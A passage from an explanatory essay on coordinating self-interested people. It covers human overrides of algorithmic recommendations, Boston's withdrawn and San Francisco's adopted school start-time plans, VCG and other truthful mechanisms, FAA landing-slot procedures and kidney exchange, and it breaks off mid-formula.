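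These results are consistent with the laboratory games. The analysts had little reason to refuse: both options were defensible, neither disadvantaged them, and nobody else had to cooperate. A driver whom a navigation service sends down a slower road, or a firm that must yield at a loading bay, has more reason to refuse. The trial shows that people may accept a recommendation with hardly any scrutiny when following it does not disadvantage them.

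Such easy compliance makes a coordinator's plan simple to carry out, but it is poor evidence that people have checked the plan against what they know. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes the usual assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. A coordinator who relies on that assumption will expect people to speak up when a recommendation is wrong for their circumstances, but in this trial many people who had their own view gave it up.

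### What overrides gain and lose

Refusing a recommendation is valuable when people know something the coordinator does not. Shops are a good place to test this because software proposes orders, stock or prices, managers can change them, and the accounts later show which choice was better.

Van Donselaar and colleagues studied a supermarket chain in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010). Software proposed each store's orders, and managers regularly moved deliveries from busy days to quiet ones. They did so because the software counted the cost of holding stock but ignored the work of unpacking it, and they knew when staff had time to fill shelves. The researchers used this pattern to design ordering rules that spread the work in the same way. A coordinator could use the information in such overrides to improve its recommendations, and managers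 would then have less need to change them.

In a field experiment at a car parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of the software's stocking choices reduced profitability by about 6% overall. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, for which the software had little history to learn from. The losses came from established products, where past sales were a good guide and the merchants had little to add.

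*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader review of 106 experiments, supports this. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, and AI has since become better at many tasks, so there are probably fewer cases now in which overriding the AI helps by correcting a plain prediction error. But a more capable model still cannot use facts that nobody has given it.

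In homes, it is less clear what counts as a loss. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments with smart thermostats in California. The devices should have saved energy by adjusting heating and cooling automatically, but the experiments found no significant effect on energy use. Thermostat records indicated that occupants' changes to the settings had eroded the savings.

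These overrides were a failure in terms of energy use, but a thermostat cannot measure how much a person with a cold values a warm room. Overriding increased the occupants' surplus if the comfort was worth more to them than the extra fuel cost, but not if they turned up the heat and forgot to turn it down again. Energy records alone cannot distinguish the two cases. To decide which overrides to respect, a coordinator needs to ask people for their reasons, or at least see whether they would still override if they bore the full cost.

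### Boston's school timetable

Families cannot individually disobey a school timetable, but families in Boston got one withdrawn, even though the coordinator was capable, the consultation was large and the plan scored well on its stated objectives.

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a competition held by Boston Public Schools to find a better way to plan its bus routes. The team's algorithm assigned students to stops, joined stops into routes and allocated buses. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the algorithm cut the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. The district then turned to school start times.

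*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains that many districts spread start times across the morning so that one bus can serve several schools in turn. Changing one school's start time can therefore change the cost of serving others. The district also wanted high schools to start later, because early starts deprive teenagers of sleep, and elementary schools to finish earlier, so that young children would get home before dark. It asked for fairness between racial groups and allowance for students with special needs.

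The plan did well by these measures, according to figures in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review. White students had been the only group whose most common start time was between eight and nine o'clock, the most desirable slot, and only 39% of them had it. Under the plan, about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group would start in that hour. The district also expected to save up to $15 million a year.

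To achieve this, the plan changed the start times of 84% of schools. Some moved by two hours or more, and some elementary schools went from 9:30 to 7:15. The district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. But families could not tell from the consultation what the changes would mean for their own child's day, and they had no way to try alternatives. They saw the timetable in December 2017, nine months before it was due to begin.

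The school committee had approved the timetable unanimously, but more than 8,000 people signed a petition against it. Parents objected to lost sleep, extra spending on after-school care and as many as three bus schedules in one household. Others said later finishes would keep teenagers from jobs and activities. Some 80 people testified against the plan at a school committee meeting, where protesters carried signs such as "Families over algorithms", and five city councillors asked for a delay. UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, recounts that the district shelved the timetable two weeks after the vote.

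Many of the protesters came from wealthier parts of the city, which stood to lose desirable start times. But two civil rights groups, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the plan, even though it gave minority students more of those times. They argued that poorer households had less flexibility and would find the new hours harder to manage.

### San Francisco's timetable

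Three years later, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue, one of the MIT team, to help with the same kind of problem. A 2019 California law barred most high schools from starting before 8:30 and middle schools before 8:00, and schools had to comply by 2022. The district's 133 schools had been using as many as 18 different start times.

In San Francisco, Delarue, now working with Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin, changed the coordinator's job by letting policymakers choose among schedules. Computing a timetable had taken about 30 minutes in Boston, but a simpler approximation of bus costs reduced this to tens of seconds. The researchers narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand schedules that were good enough and would not strain the bus budget. Policymakers could then tick boxes in a spreadsheet to set conditions and see the best schedules that met them.

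By April 2021 the district had chosen school start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Nearby elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. The new hours saved almost $5.5 million a year in transport. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the researchers' account, calls this the first optimisation-driven change of school start times in the United States.

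Their explanation is that knowledge was divided. Policymakers knew what the district needed but could not calculate its effect on the buses, while the researchers could do the calculations but did not know which conditions mattered. When each change requires another round of meetings and computation, both sides spend much of their time waiting. In the researchers' model, letting the two work more independently matters more than making either one faster at its own job. Giving policymakers a quick tool does this, because they can discover what they want by seeing how each option would affect the buses.

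Accounts differ on how much families took part. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), which uses the case to test AI agents for scheduling, lists parents and principals among those who explored the options. The researchers' summary and UVA Darden describe a tool for policymakers, so it is unclear whether families helped shape the timetable or only found it tolerable.

INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the study, reports that a majority of elementary school families and staff approved of the new start times in a survey with nearly 28,000 responses. The survey took place a year after the change, when people had adapted to it. In a similar survey in Boston in December 2017, people would have been judging disruption they had not yet experienced.

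### What went wrong in Boston

Opacity, losses and missing information could each explain the revolt. MIT's Joichi Ito, quoted in The Regulatory Review, favoured the first explanation. He thought people would have accepted the plan as better overall if they had understood its aims, though he was less sure that privileged families would willingly give up good start times. *Let's Have a Conversation* similarly attributes the failure to people feeling excluded.

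The bus routes are evidence that opacity was not the main reason parents objected. The same team had designed the routes for the same district, with an algorithm that was no easier for parents to inspect. Boston kept the new routes when it dropped the timetable, eliminating about 50 buses and saving an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. Changing a bus route may add a few minutes to a child's trip, whereas moving a school's start time from 9:30 to 7:15 can conflict with a parent's job. Families tolerated an algorithm they could not check as long as it caused them little disruption. The protests also grew once the consequences became clear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people objected because they did not understand.

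The size and suddenness of the losses explain more. According to the education news outlet K-12 Dive, Bertsimas, who led the MIT team, told an audience that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". A family that lost two hours knew it at once, while one that gained a better start time had to rearrange its mornings before it could get the benefit it expected.

Missing information, however, explains better than losses in start times alone why groups representing the plan's intended beneficiaries opposed it. The model treated a start between eight and nine as an advantage for any student, but whether a new start time suits a household depends on parents' shifts, childcare and the schools that siblings attend. The district could probably have identified siblings from its enrolment records, but not whether a parent would lose a job by arriving at nine. The consultation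 was the obvious chance to ask, but families could not say how a timetable they had not seen would affect them.

San Francisco's success fits this reading but does not prove it. Its policymakers could add conditions that the researchers had not thought of and reject schedules that imposed too much on particular schools. But San Francisco also had advantages unrelated to the tool. State law required later starts, so the city could not lawfully keep the old timetable. Schools were teaching remotely during the pandemic, and families would have to rebuild their routines anyway when classrooms reopened. With only two cities to compare and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much the spreadsheet contributed.

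Boston could have rerun its algorithm with more weight on stability, especially for families with children at several schools. Goodman thinks this might have won more support, but points out that it would also have been less equitable, because it would have kept more of the old timetable's unequal start times.

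## Why reports are biased, and what payments can repair

Boston's families did not know what information the school district needed from them. Some airlines, hospitals and food banks know what a coordinator needs but gain by giving it false information.

The households on the street with three electric cars and enough power to charge two are in that position. A charge is worth £10 to A, £6 to B and £4 to C. C could take B's place by exaggerating how much a charge is worth to it, which would cut the total surplus from £16 to £14.

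A and B can exaggerate too. When charging is free, a higher claim can only improve a household's chances, so each household does best to claim as much as the form allows. If the limit is £20, all three claim £20 and the coordinator has to pick two at random. The pairs A and B (£16), A and C (£14), and B and C (£10) are equally likely, so the expected surplus is £13.33. Splitting the supply evenly among the three cars, without asking anyone, would give the street the same surplus.

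More computing power does not help, because three identical claims contain no information about who values a charge most. The coordinator cannot correct for the exaggeration either, because every household sends the same number whatever its true value. If households always doubled their values, the coordinator could recover the true ones by halving the reports.

If the coordinator makes winners pay what they claim, exaggerating becomes expensive, but people then have a reason to understate. A would like to claim just over £4, which is enough to beat C, but has to guess what C will claim. If A guesses £3 and claims £3.50, C gets the charge and the street loses £6. The coordinator can fix this by charging each winner the lowest claim that would still have won. *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms* (Hirvonen and Ranjbaran, 2026) explains that such a rule in effect works out the winner's best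 claim for them.

### Charging people for what they cost others

The general version of this rule is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It has two parts.

First, the coordinator pays each household the total value that the other households report getting from the plan. A's payoff is then its own value plus everyone else's, which is the surplus of the whole street. A therefore wants the coordinator to find the best plan, and the coordinator can do that only if A reports its true value. But the coordinator has to pay A £6, B £10 and C £16, a total of £32 for a plan worth £16.

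Second, the coordinator deducts from each household the most that the others could have got without it, an amount that the household's own report cannot change. If A were absent, B and C would both charge and get £10 between them. A therefore receives £6, owes £10 and pays a net £4. B receives £10, owes £14 and also pays £4. C receives £16, owes £16 and pays nothing.

Each household pays for the loss its presence causes the others. A and B each pay £4 because, if either were absent, C would get a charge worth £4.

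In symbols, let r_j(x) be the value that household *j* reports for plan *x*, and let x* be the plan with the highest total reported value. Household *i* pays

p_i = max over x of Σ r_j(x) − Σ r_j(x*),

where both sums run over all the households except *i*. If its true value for a plan is v_i(x), its payoff is

v_i(x*) − p_i = [v_i(x*) + Σ r_j(x*)] − max over x of Σ r_j(x).

Household *i*'s report does not affect the last term. The expression in square brackets is the total surplus, with household *i* counted at its true value and the others at their reported values. Household *i* can affect this surplus only by changing which plan the coordinator chooses. If household *i* reports honestly, the coordinator chooses the plan that maximizes the surplus, so household *i* cannot gain by lying.

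On the street, the possible lies turn out as follows:

| Household | If it is honest | If it lies |
|---|---|---|
| A (£10) | Pays £4 and gains £6 | A claim above £4 changes nothing; a lower one loses the charge and the £6 |
| B (£6) | Pays £4 and gains £2 | A claim above £4 changes nothing; a lower one loses the charge and the £2 |
| C (£4) | Pays nothing and gets no charge | A claim above £6 wins B's place but costs £6, for a loss of £2 |

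VCG is a truthful mechanism, which means that honesty is each household's best choice even if the others lie. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, point out that this saves participants the work of finding out about their rivals. They also report that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism that makes honesty best in this sense, always finds the best plan and takes no money from those who get nothing. A coordinator that wants all three properties has to accept VCG's drawbacks.

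VCG measures every value in money and assumes that people can pay. A household that values a charge at £10 but has only £3 to spend cannot safely report £10, and Ausubel and Milgrom show that honesty may no longer be the best choice for bidders with limited budgets. VCG also encourages honest reports but does not enforce the allocation. The coordinator must still be able to switch off C's charger, or C will report honestly and then plug in for free.

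### A sale between two people

Coordination is harder when participants, unlike the households on the street, already own what the coordinator wants to move and can refuse to give it up. The simplest case is Myerson's sale, in which each side knows only its own value. The seller values the item at either $0 (eager) or $80 (reluctant), and the buyer values it at either $100 (eager) or $20 (reluctant). Each side is equally likely to be eager or reluctant, and trade is worthwhile unless both are reluctant.

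With the price set halfway between the two reports, an eager seller expected $45 from claiming $80 and $30 from honesty. The lie lost a $10 sale to a reluctant buyer but raised the price an eager buyer paid from $50 to $90. An eager buyer had the same reason to lie.

People may lie only some of the time. In one equilibrium that Myerson works out, eager buyers and sellers each pretend to be reluctant 60% of the time. Two eager traders then reach a deal only 64% of the time, and an eager trader and a reluctant one do so only 40% of the time. Overall, 39% of meetings end without a trade that would have benefited both sides.

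The coordinator did better by making a liar risk losing the sale, and a short calculation shows how large that risk has to be. Let two eager traders always trade at $50. If only one side is eager, let them trade with probability *q*, at a price that gives the eager side a profit of *y*. An eager seller is honest if

½qy + ½ × 50 ≥ ½q(100 − y), which simplifies to q ≤ 25/(50 − y).

The left side of the first inequality is the expected profit from honesty, and the right side is the expected profit from claiming $80. A larger *y* allows more trade, but *y* cannot exceed 20 because a buyer who values the object at $20 will not pay more than that. The highest possible *q* is therefore 25/30, or 5/6, so even the best plan of this kind misses a worthwhile trade one time in twelve.

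That plan leaves reluctant traders with no profit. If the coordinator wants to give them $10 when they trade, *y* falls to 10 and the probability of trade falls to 5/8.

No honest plan can achieve every worthwhile trade here without outside money. If a plan did achieve them all, an eager seller could pretend to be reluctant and still sell to an eager buyer for at least $80. Because half of buyers are eager, the seller could expect at least $40 from pretending, so honesty must bring at least as much. The same goes for an eager buyer. Each side is eager half the time, so the plan has to give the two of them a combined average of at least $40 per meeting. The trades create only $35 on average, so an outsider would have to contribute at least $5.

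Myerson and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this difficulty is general. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- One seller and one buyer may trade a single object, and each cares only about expected profit.
- Each side's value is private and independent of the other's.
- Each value can lie anywhere within a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.

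Under these assumptions, no mechanism can bring about every worthwhile trade in equilibrium if both sides take part willingly and nobody adds money from outside. By the revelation principle, this result applies to haggling and auctions as much as to a coordinator.

If every buyer values the object more than every seller does, a fixed price between the sellers' range of values and the buyers' is enough. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. Myerson shows this by reversing the ownership in the example. If the object starts with the person who values it at $20 or $100, the only worthwhile trade is from a $20 owner to an $80 buyer, and a fixed price of $50 achieves it every time. How well a coordinator can do therefore depends partly on who owned what beforehand.

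Giving people no stake in the decision can also make them honest, but it may remove their reason to work hard. In another of Myerson's examples, a public investor wants to fund only competent managers. If managers earn the same whether or not they get the money, an incompetent one gains nothing by claiming to be competent. But if success also depends on effort nobody can observe, equal pay gives a funded manager no reason to obey an instruction to be diligent. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds, which happens half the time if the manager is diligent and a quarter of the time if the manager abuses the position for a private benefit of 30. To prefer diligence, the manager must be 120 better off after success than after failure. A manager with no savings to lose can't be fined for failure, so the investor must pay 120 after success, or 60 on average. The project's expected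 profit before that pay is only 20, so the investor cannot afford it.

### Choices without money

Many coordinators cannot use payments, because the law forbids them or people would find them offensive. Suppose nine households have to choose a site for a shared charger, and the site with the most first choices wins.

| Households | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | School | Park | Church |
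| Three | Church | Park | School |
| Two | Park | Church | School |

If everyone is honest, the school wins with four votes. But if the two households that prefer the park claim to prefer the church, the church wins by five votes to four. Both households like the church better than the school, so they benefit from lying.

Another voting rule would not remove the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that choose one outcome from people's rankings without using chance. It applies when at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order. Under such a rule, honesty is always everyone's best choice only if the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular person's favourite always wins.

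Relaxing any one of these assumptions can remove the incentive to misreport. If there are only two outcomes, households have no reason to misreport their preferences in a majority vote. If the rule may involve chance, the coordinator can pick one household at random and follow its ranking. This also gives households no reason to misreport, but it ignores everyone else's ranking.

The coordinator may also know that some rankings will not occur. Suppose the school, the park and the church stand in that order along one road, and no household prefers a site further from its favourite to a nearer one in the same direction. The coordinator can line up the nine favourites in road order and choose the fifth, which is the park. A household that prefers the school already counts on the school's side of the middle, so if lying changes the result at all, it moves it further from the school.

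Payments work for a similar reason. VCG assumes that everyone would rather pay less for the same plan and can state in pounds how much better one plan is than another. These assumptions rule out many of the rankings that the theorem allows, but a coordinator that cannot collect or make payments cannot use VCG.

### Why few coordinators use VCG

Ausubel and Milgrom describe practical uses of VCG as "rare at best", although Facebook was using it to sell advertising by 2014. They argue that complexity alone does not explain this rarity, because other auctions for packages of items have worked for London bus routes and Chilean school milk. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* goes further, arguing that research has limited practical value if it insists on keeping honesty as everyone's best choice at the expense of other practical concerns. Four difficulties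 matter most for a coordinator.

VCG's payments do not balance. On the street, A and B pay the coordinator £8 between them. Suppose it divides the £8 equally, so that each household gets £2.67 back. If C then claims £5.99 instead of £4, C still does not win a charge, but A and B each pay £5.99 and C's refund rises to £3.99. The refunds once again give C a reason to lie, so the money generally has to leave the group, as Hirvonen and Ranjbaran note.

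When a coordinator arranges trades between buyers and sellers, it runs a deficit instead. In Myerson's sale, VCG would charge the buyer the seller's value and pay the seller the buyer's value. If the seller valued the item at $0 and the buyer valued it at $100, the trade would cost the coordinator $100. Vickrey warned in 1961 that a public marketing agency would have to pay suppliers more than it received from purchasers.

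*Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2012) offers a partial solution. One of its examples is a taxi dispatcher whose drivers may lie about where they are to get more fares. The dispatcher pays each driver what all the other drivers earn, then deducts what it expected them to earn at the start of the day. The deduction is based on starting positions the dispatcher already knows, so drivers can't change it by lying later. The payments and deductions cancel out on average, but on a bad day a driver may owe more than the fares bring in and would rather leave the scheme. *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the payments are small compared with what the task earns. It gives the example of virtual power plants, which coordinate many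 small users and producers of electricity and may save far more than they spend on incentives.

VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. A and B could pay C £1 to claim nothing. Their fees would then fall from £8 to zero, because nobody else would claim to want the power. The right cars would still charge, so only the coordinator would lose money.

Collusion can also lead to the wrong plan. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a government is selling two radio licences. Firm 1 wants both or neither and values the pair at $2 billion. Firms 2 and 3 each want one licence and value it at $0.5 billion, so firm 1 should win. But if firms 2 and 3 each claim $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing, because its presence doesn't reduce the total value the others report. Without firm 2, for example, the others could get at most $2 billion, which firm 3 already claims to get. Surplus falls from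 $2 billion to $1 billion.

Neither small firm could have done this alone. If only firm 2 had exaggerated, it would have won a licence worth $0.5 billion to it and paid $1.5 billion. But a single company could register under two names and submit both exaggerated reports.

Losing bidders cannot gain this way if every participant treats the items as substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never makes them want less of another. The households on the street meet this condition because each wants just one charge and all the charges are alike. The condition would fail if a household had a van that needed both charging places.

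The third difficulty is that VCG requires people to disclose what they would really pay. Households may fear that the coordinator will later use their reports to raise their fees, and firms have similar worries. Xie and colleagues describe companies that could save money by ordering supplies together but consider their demand rates and storage costs secret.

Disclosing bids to the public can also cause trouble. According to Ausubel and Milgrom, people have sometimes been outraged when the winners of government assets paid much less than they had bid, and such outrage can lead a government to cancel or renegotiate a sale. VCG can also charge two bidders different prices for the same thing. In one of their examples, two bidders each bid 12 for a single item and each win one, but one pays 8 and the other pays 1. Still, the desire for privacy does not always prevent honest reporting. Encryption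 now lets people check an auction's result without seeing the bids, and many people tell eBay their maximum price.

The fourth difficulty is that VCG requires the coordinator to find the exact best plan. On the street that means comparing three pairs of cars, but 30 different items can make more than a billion packages. For problems that large, coordinators often use algorithms that quickly find a good plan but may miss the best one. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show that using such an algorithm with VCG usually removes the incentive to report honestly.

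They give a deliberately simple example in which an algorithm sells one item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would therefore do better by bidding less than Bob, but then Bob would want to bid less than Alice, and so on. No bidder has a bid that is best regardless of what the others bid, and even Carol may win.

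More sensible algorithms have the same problem. Suppose a van driver who needs both charging places, and values them at £11, competes with A (£10) and B (£6), who need one each. A quick algorithm accepts the highest claim first, then whatever still fits. If everyone is honest, it picks the van, for a surplus of £11, although charging A and B would yield £16. If A claims £12, the algorithm picks A and then B. Under VCG's formula, A pays £5, the difference between the £11 the others would get without A and the £6 they get with A. A gains £5 by lying, and the surplus rises to £16.

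This happens because VCG gives each participant a payoff that rises and falls with total surplus. If the algorithm misses a better plan, a participant may gain by lying to lead it to that plan. But the participant has to guess whether the lie will help. If B is away, A displaces the van and pays £11 for a charge worth £10, losing £1.

Nisan and Ronen prove that the problem is almost universal. They call an algorithm reasonable if, whenever only one person wants an item, that person gets it. In auctions of many different items, VCG payments with a reasonable algorithm make honesty everyone's best choice only if the algorithm always finds the exact optimum. Better computers and algorithms therefore help with this problem, but they could not make up for the false claims on the street.

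Nisan and Ronen also propose a remedy, the second-chance mechanism. A reports £10 honestly but also asks the coordinator to try the algorithm as if A had claimed £12. The coordinator runs it both ways, compares the results using the real reports, and keeps the better plan. It charges A and B if B is at home, and the van if B is away. A doesn't have to guess which claim would work better, and the street benefits from A's idea without risking a worse plan.

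### Setting prices among neighbours

Hirvonen and Ranjbaran require neither a central computer nor an exactly optimal solution. They study problems in which each participant competes only with its neighbours and has one private number. Another street can serve as an example of how their mechanism chooses among competing neighbours.

Five houses stand in a row. Each pair of neighbours shares a cable that can charge only one car at a time, so two neighbours cannot both charge. A charge is worth £6 to house 1, £8 to house 2, £7 to house 3, £9 to house 4 and £5 to house 5. The houses' devices carry out the following steps.

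1. They agree on a way to break ties between neighbours.
2. Each house sends its claim to the houses next door and to nobody else.
3. A house with a higher claim than all its remaining neighbours wins a charge, and those neighbours drop out. The devices repeat this until every house has won or dropped out. Here houses 2 and 4 win in the first round and the others drop out.
4. Each house that dropped out tells each winning neighbour whether it has another winning neighbour with a higher claim than its own. House 3 tells both winners that it does, since it stands between them. Houses 1 and 5 have no other neighbour.
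5. Each winner looks at the neighbours that would otherwise have won, and pays the highest of their claims. House 2 did not keep house 3 out by itself, so it pays house 1's £6. House 4 likewise pays house 5's £5. An outside body collects the money.

Each price is the lowest claim with which the house would still have won, so a winner cannot reduce its price by claiming less. A loser cannot gain by claiming more. House 3, for example, would have to outbid house 4, and would then pay £9 for a charge worth £7.

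The mechanism depends on a result that Myerson published in 1981. When each participant's private information is a single number, prices of this kind make honesty each participant's best choice under any rule where a higher claim never turns a winner into a loser. The rule need not find the best plan. With the van, for example, the quick algorithm could charge A £11, the amount it needs to beat the van's claim. A would then have no reason to exaggerate, but the street would get the £11 plan instead of the £16 one.

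The mechanism gives the row of houses £17, while letting houses 1, 3 and 5 charge would have yielded £18. The general guarantee is much weaker. The mechanism achieves at least half the best possible surplus if no house has more than two competing neighbours, and at least a tenth if some have up to ten. But it remains fast in very large networks, because the number of rounds depends mainly on how many neighbours a house has and how many different claims are possible.

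These results assume that the devices follow the procedure. If households control their own devices, Hirvonen and Ranjbaran need a modified version in which neighbours break ties by combining random numbers, so that neither can determine the outcome alone. Honesty is then best only if the other households are also honest and follow the procedure, and an outside body has to penalise any cheating that households detect. Many other rules fail in this setting. For instance, if a rule favours houses with few neighbours, a device can report to each neighbour that it has no others. The mechanism also reveals every household's claims to its neighbours, who may be the people it least wants to have that information.

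Some plans, such as how much each electric car should charge in each hour of the day, involve more than one number. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks with Self-interested Agents* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) keeps VCG's payments for such problems but lets the participants compute the plan themselves. In a simulation with four cars, the cars' software jointly computes five plans at once. One includes every car, and each of the other four leaves out a different car to show what the rest could have achieved without it. A central unit takes the median of the cars' final proposals, collects each car's reported cost for the resulting plans, and calculates the payments.

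A spiteful owner could raise a neighbour's bill by understating costs in the negotiation that leaves the neighbour out, which would make the neighbour's presence seem to cost the others more than it does. To deter this, each car also reports during the negotiation how quickly its costs would change if its charging changed. The central unit checks whether all of a car's figures could come from the same underlying costs, and adds a penalty if they could not.

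With enough rounds of negotiation, the most anyone can gain by lying becomes as small as the designer likes. The proof assumes that each owner chooses any lies before the negotiation begins and avoids anything that might trigger the penalty. It does not cover software that monitors its neighbours and changes its reports during the negotiation, which is a serious gap if capable AI agents do the negotiating.

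*Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (Chen, Egerstedt and Wang, 2025) uses no payments or central unit. It describes a car owner who wants to charge after midnight, when others do too. The owner falsely reports that the rest of the household will use little electricity before midnight and a lot afterwards. The software then moves another car's charging to before midnight, which lowers demand after midnight and makes the owner's charging cheaper.

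To prevent this, the method adds random noise to the messages between cars, so one owner's report can hardly affect anyone else's schedule. An owner may still gain by lying, but the gain stays below a fixed limit however long the computation runs. The designer has to decide how low to set that limit, because a lower limit makes it harder for the cars to reach the best plan.

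## Airlines, hospitals and food banks: how slanted reports were dealt with

In the United States, the coordinators that handle delayed flights, kidney exchanges and donated food do not use VCG payments. Airlines have avoided cash markets for landing slots, the law forbids paying for kidneys, and the charity Feeding America did not want a food bank's fund-raising success to decide how much food it got. These coordinators needed other ways to make honest reports worthwhile, and some of those methods have worked better than others. Electricity grids do use money, but they combine it with meters and close supervision.

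### Landing slots in bad weather

When a storm is about to reduce the number of planes an airport can land, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a later landing slot. To avoid wasting slots, the FAA needs to know which flights are late for other reasons and which ones the airlines will cancel. Only the airlines know this, and until the late 1990s they often had good reason not to share it.

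Suppose an airport normally lands a plane every five minutes, and a storm cuts this to one every ten. Three airlines have five flights due: A1 at 4:00, B1 at 4:05, C1 at 4:10, A2 at 4:15 and B2 at 4:20. No flight can arrive early. The FAA's older procedure, Grover-Jack, assigned slots in order of the earliest arrival times the airlines reported. If nothing else goes wrong, C1 gets the third slot, at 4:20.

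Suppose that C1 needs a repair and cannot land before 4:18. If airline C does not report the repair, C1 still gets the 4:20 slot and the repair does not delay it. If C reports the repair, A2 moves ahead and C1 has to wait until 4:30. The industry called this the "double penalty". The FAA acknowledged that airlines would not send in such information, in an account that *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) quotes at length. An airline that reported a cancellation could lose the slot altogether. In a 1996 memo, officials at the Department of Transportation wondered how to detect an airline that was holding a slot it did not plan to use. They also worried that airlines might invent extra flights to hold slots.

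The FAA and the airlines then agreed on new procedures. According to NEXTOR (2002), a university research centre for aviation, these were meant to encourage airlines to provide up-to-date information, or at least not to penalise them for doing so.

Under ration-by-schedule, the FAA assigns the reduced number of slots in the order of the original timetable. Reported delays no longer change the order, so C1 keeps its 4:20 slot whether or not C reports the repair. An airline may also put any of its flights into any of its slots.

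A second procedure, compression, fills the gaps that cancellations and long delays leave. The FAA has used it since 1998, typically once an hour while a programme lasts. It works as follows:

1. Take the earliest empty slot.
2. If the airline that holds it has a later flight that could use it, move the earliest such flight up.
3. Otherwise, move up the earliest later flight of any airline that could use it. The airline that gave up the empty slot receives the slot which that flight leaves behind.
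4. Repeat with the newly empty slot until no flight can move up.

Suppose that airline B cancels B1:

| Slot | After ration-by-schedule | After B cancels B1 | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | A1 | A1 | A1 |
| 4:10 | B1 | empty | C1 |
| 4:20 | C1 | C1 | B2 |
| 4:30 | A2 | A2 | A2 |
| 4:40 | B2 | B2 | empty |

B2 cannot arrive by 4:10, so C1 takes that slot and B receives C1's old slot in return. B2 then lands at 4:20, which is 20 minutes earlier than if B had not reported the cancellation. If the FAA had instead moved every later flight up one place, A2 would have taken the 4:20 slot and B2 would have gained only 10 minutes. Vossen and Ball therefore treat compression as a kind of trading, with the FAA as the go-between, in *Slot Trading Opportunities in Collaborative Ground Delay Programs* (2006).

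Schummer and Vohra prove that airlines cannot gain by misreporting when their flights could arrive. Compression uses these reports only to check whether a flight could use a particular slot. An airline that reports too late a time misses slots its flight could have used, and one that reports too early a time may get a slot its flight cannot reach. In the proof, an airline is better off only if at least one of its flights lands earlier and none lands later, so the result does not cover an airline that would delay a small plane to speed up a full one.

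The new procedures saved airlines about $65 million a year in 1998 and 1999, according to an estimate that Schummer and Vohra cite. Bad weather costs airlines billions of dollars a year, but much of that is unavoidable.

Airlines can still sometimes gain by hiding a cancellation. In one of Schummer and Vohra's examples, an airline has two empty slots it cannot use. If it gives up both, another airline's late flight takes the earlier one, and the first airline gets a uselessly late slot in exchange. If it hides the earlier slot behind an invented flight, the late flight instead moves into one of the second airline's own empty slots. The first airline can then trade its remaining empty slot for one it can use, and its flight lands one place earlier than if it had been honest. Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last* suggests that other airlines and the FAA would probably notice and that the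 gain would not be worth the trouble. Schummer and Vohra leave open how often such opportunities arise.

The FAA also does not ask airlines what a delay costs them. Schummer and Abizada (2017) offer a partial justification in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems*: if a rule always reassigned slots with full efficiency, airlines could sometimes gain by misreporting arrival times, delay costs or cancellations. But without cost information, the FAA treats a full jet and a half-empty one the same, though an airline that owns both can swap their slots.

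Airlines can propose trades to one another, such as offering to cancel one flight if another can move up (Vossen and Ball, 2003). But Schummer and Vohra consider the process too cumbersome to capture all the possible gains. A cash market could reflect the cost of delays, but it might price out flights to small towns and give airlines a reason to hoard slots for resale. It would also reveal to others how much each airline values a slot. Proposals for encrypted trading address this problem.

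### Kidney exchange

Around 800 Americans a year received kidneys through exchanges in the late 2010s. Each had a willing but incompatible donor, so pairs of patients and donors swapped kidneys with other pairs. National platforms coordinate these swaps by collecting pairs from many hospitals and searching for the plan with the most transplants. The platforms would do best with every pair in the country, but hospitals decide which pairs to submit.

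Some patient-donor pairs are much more useful to a platform than others. Patients with blood type O can accept kidneys only from type O donors, while type O donors can give to tissue-compatible patients of any blood type. A type A patient with a type O donor is therefore easy to match, but the far more common pair of a type O patient with a type A donor is hard to match.

Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, illustrate the consequences with a simple model that has only these two blood types. The number of transplants a large platform can arrange is

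2 × (easy pairs) + 1 × (pairs with the same blood type) + 0 × (hard pairs).

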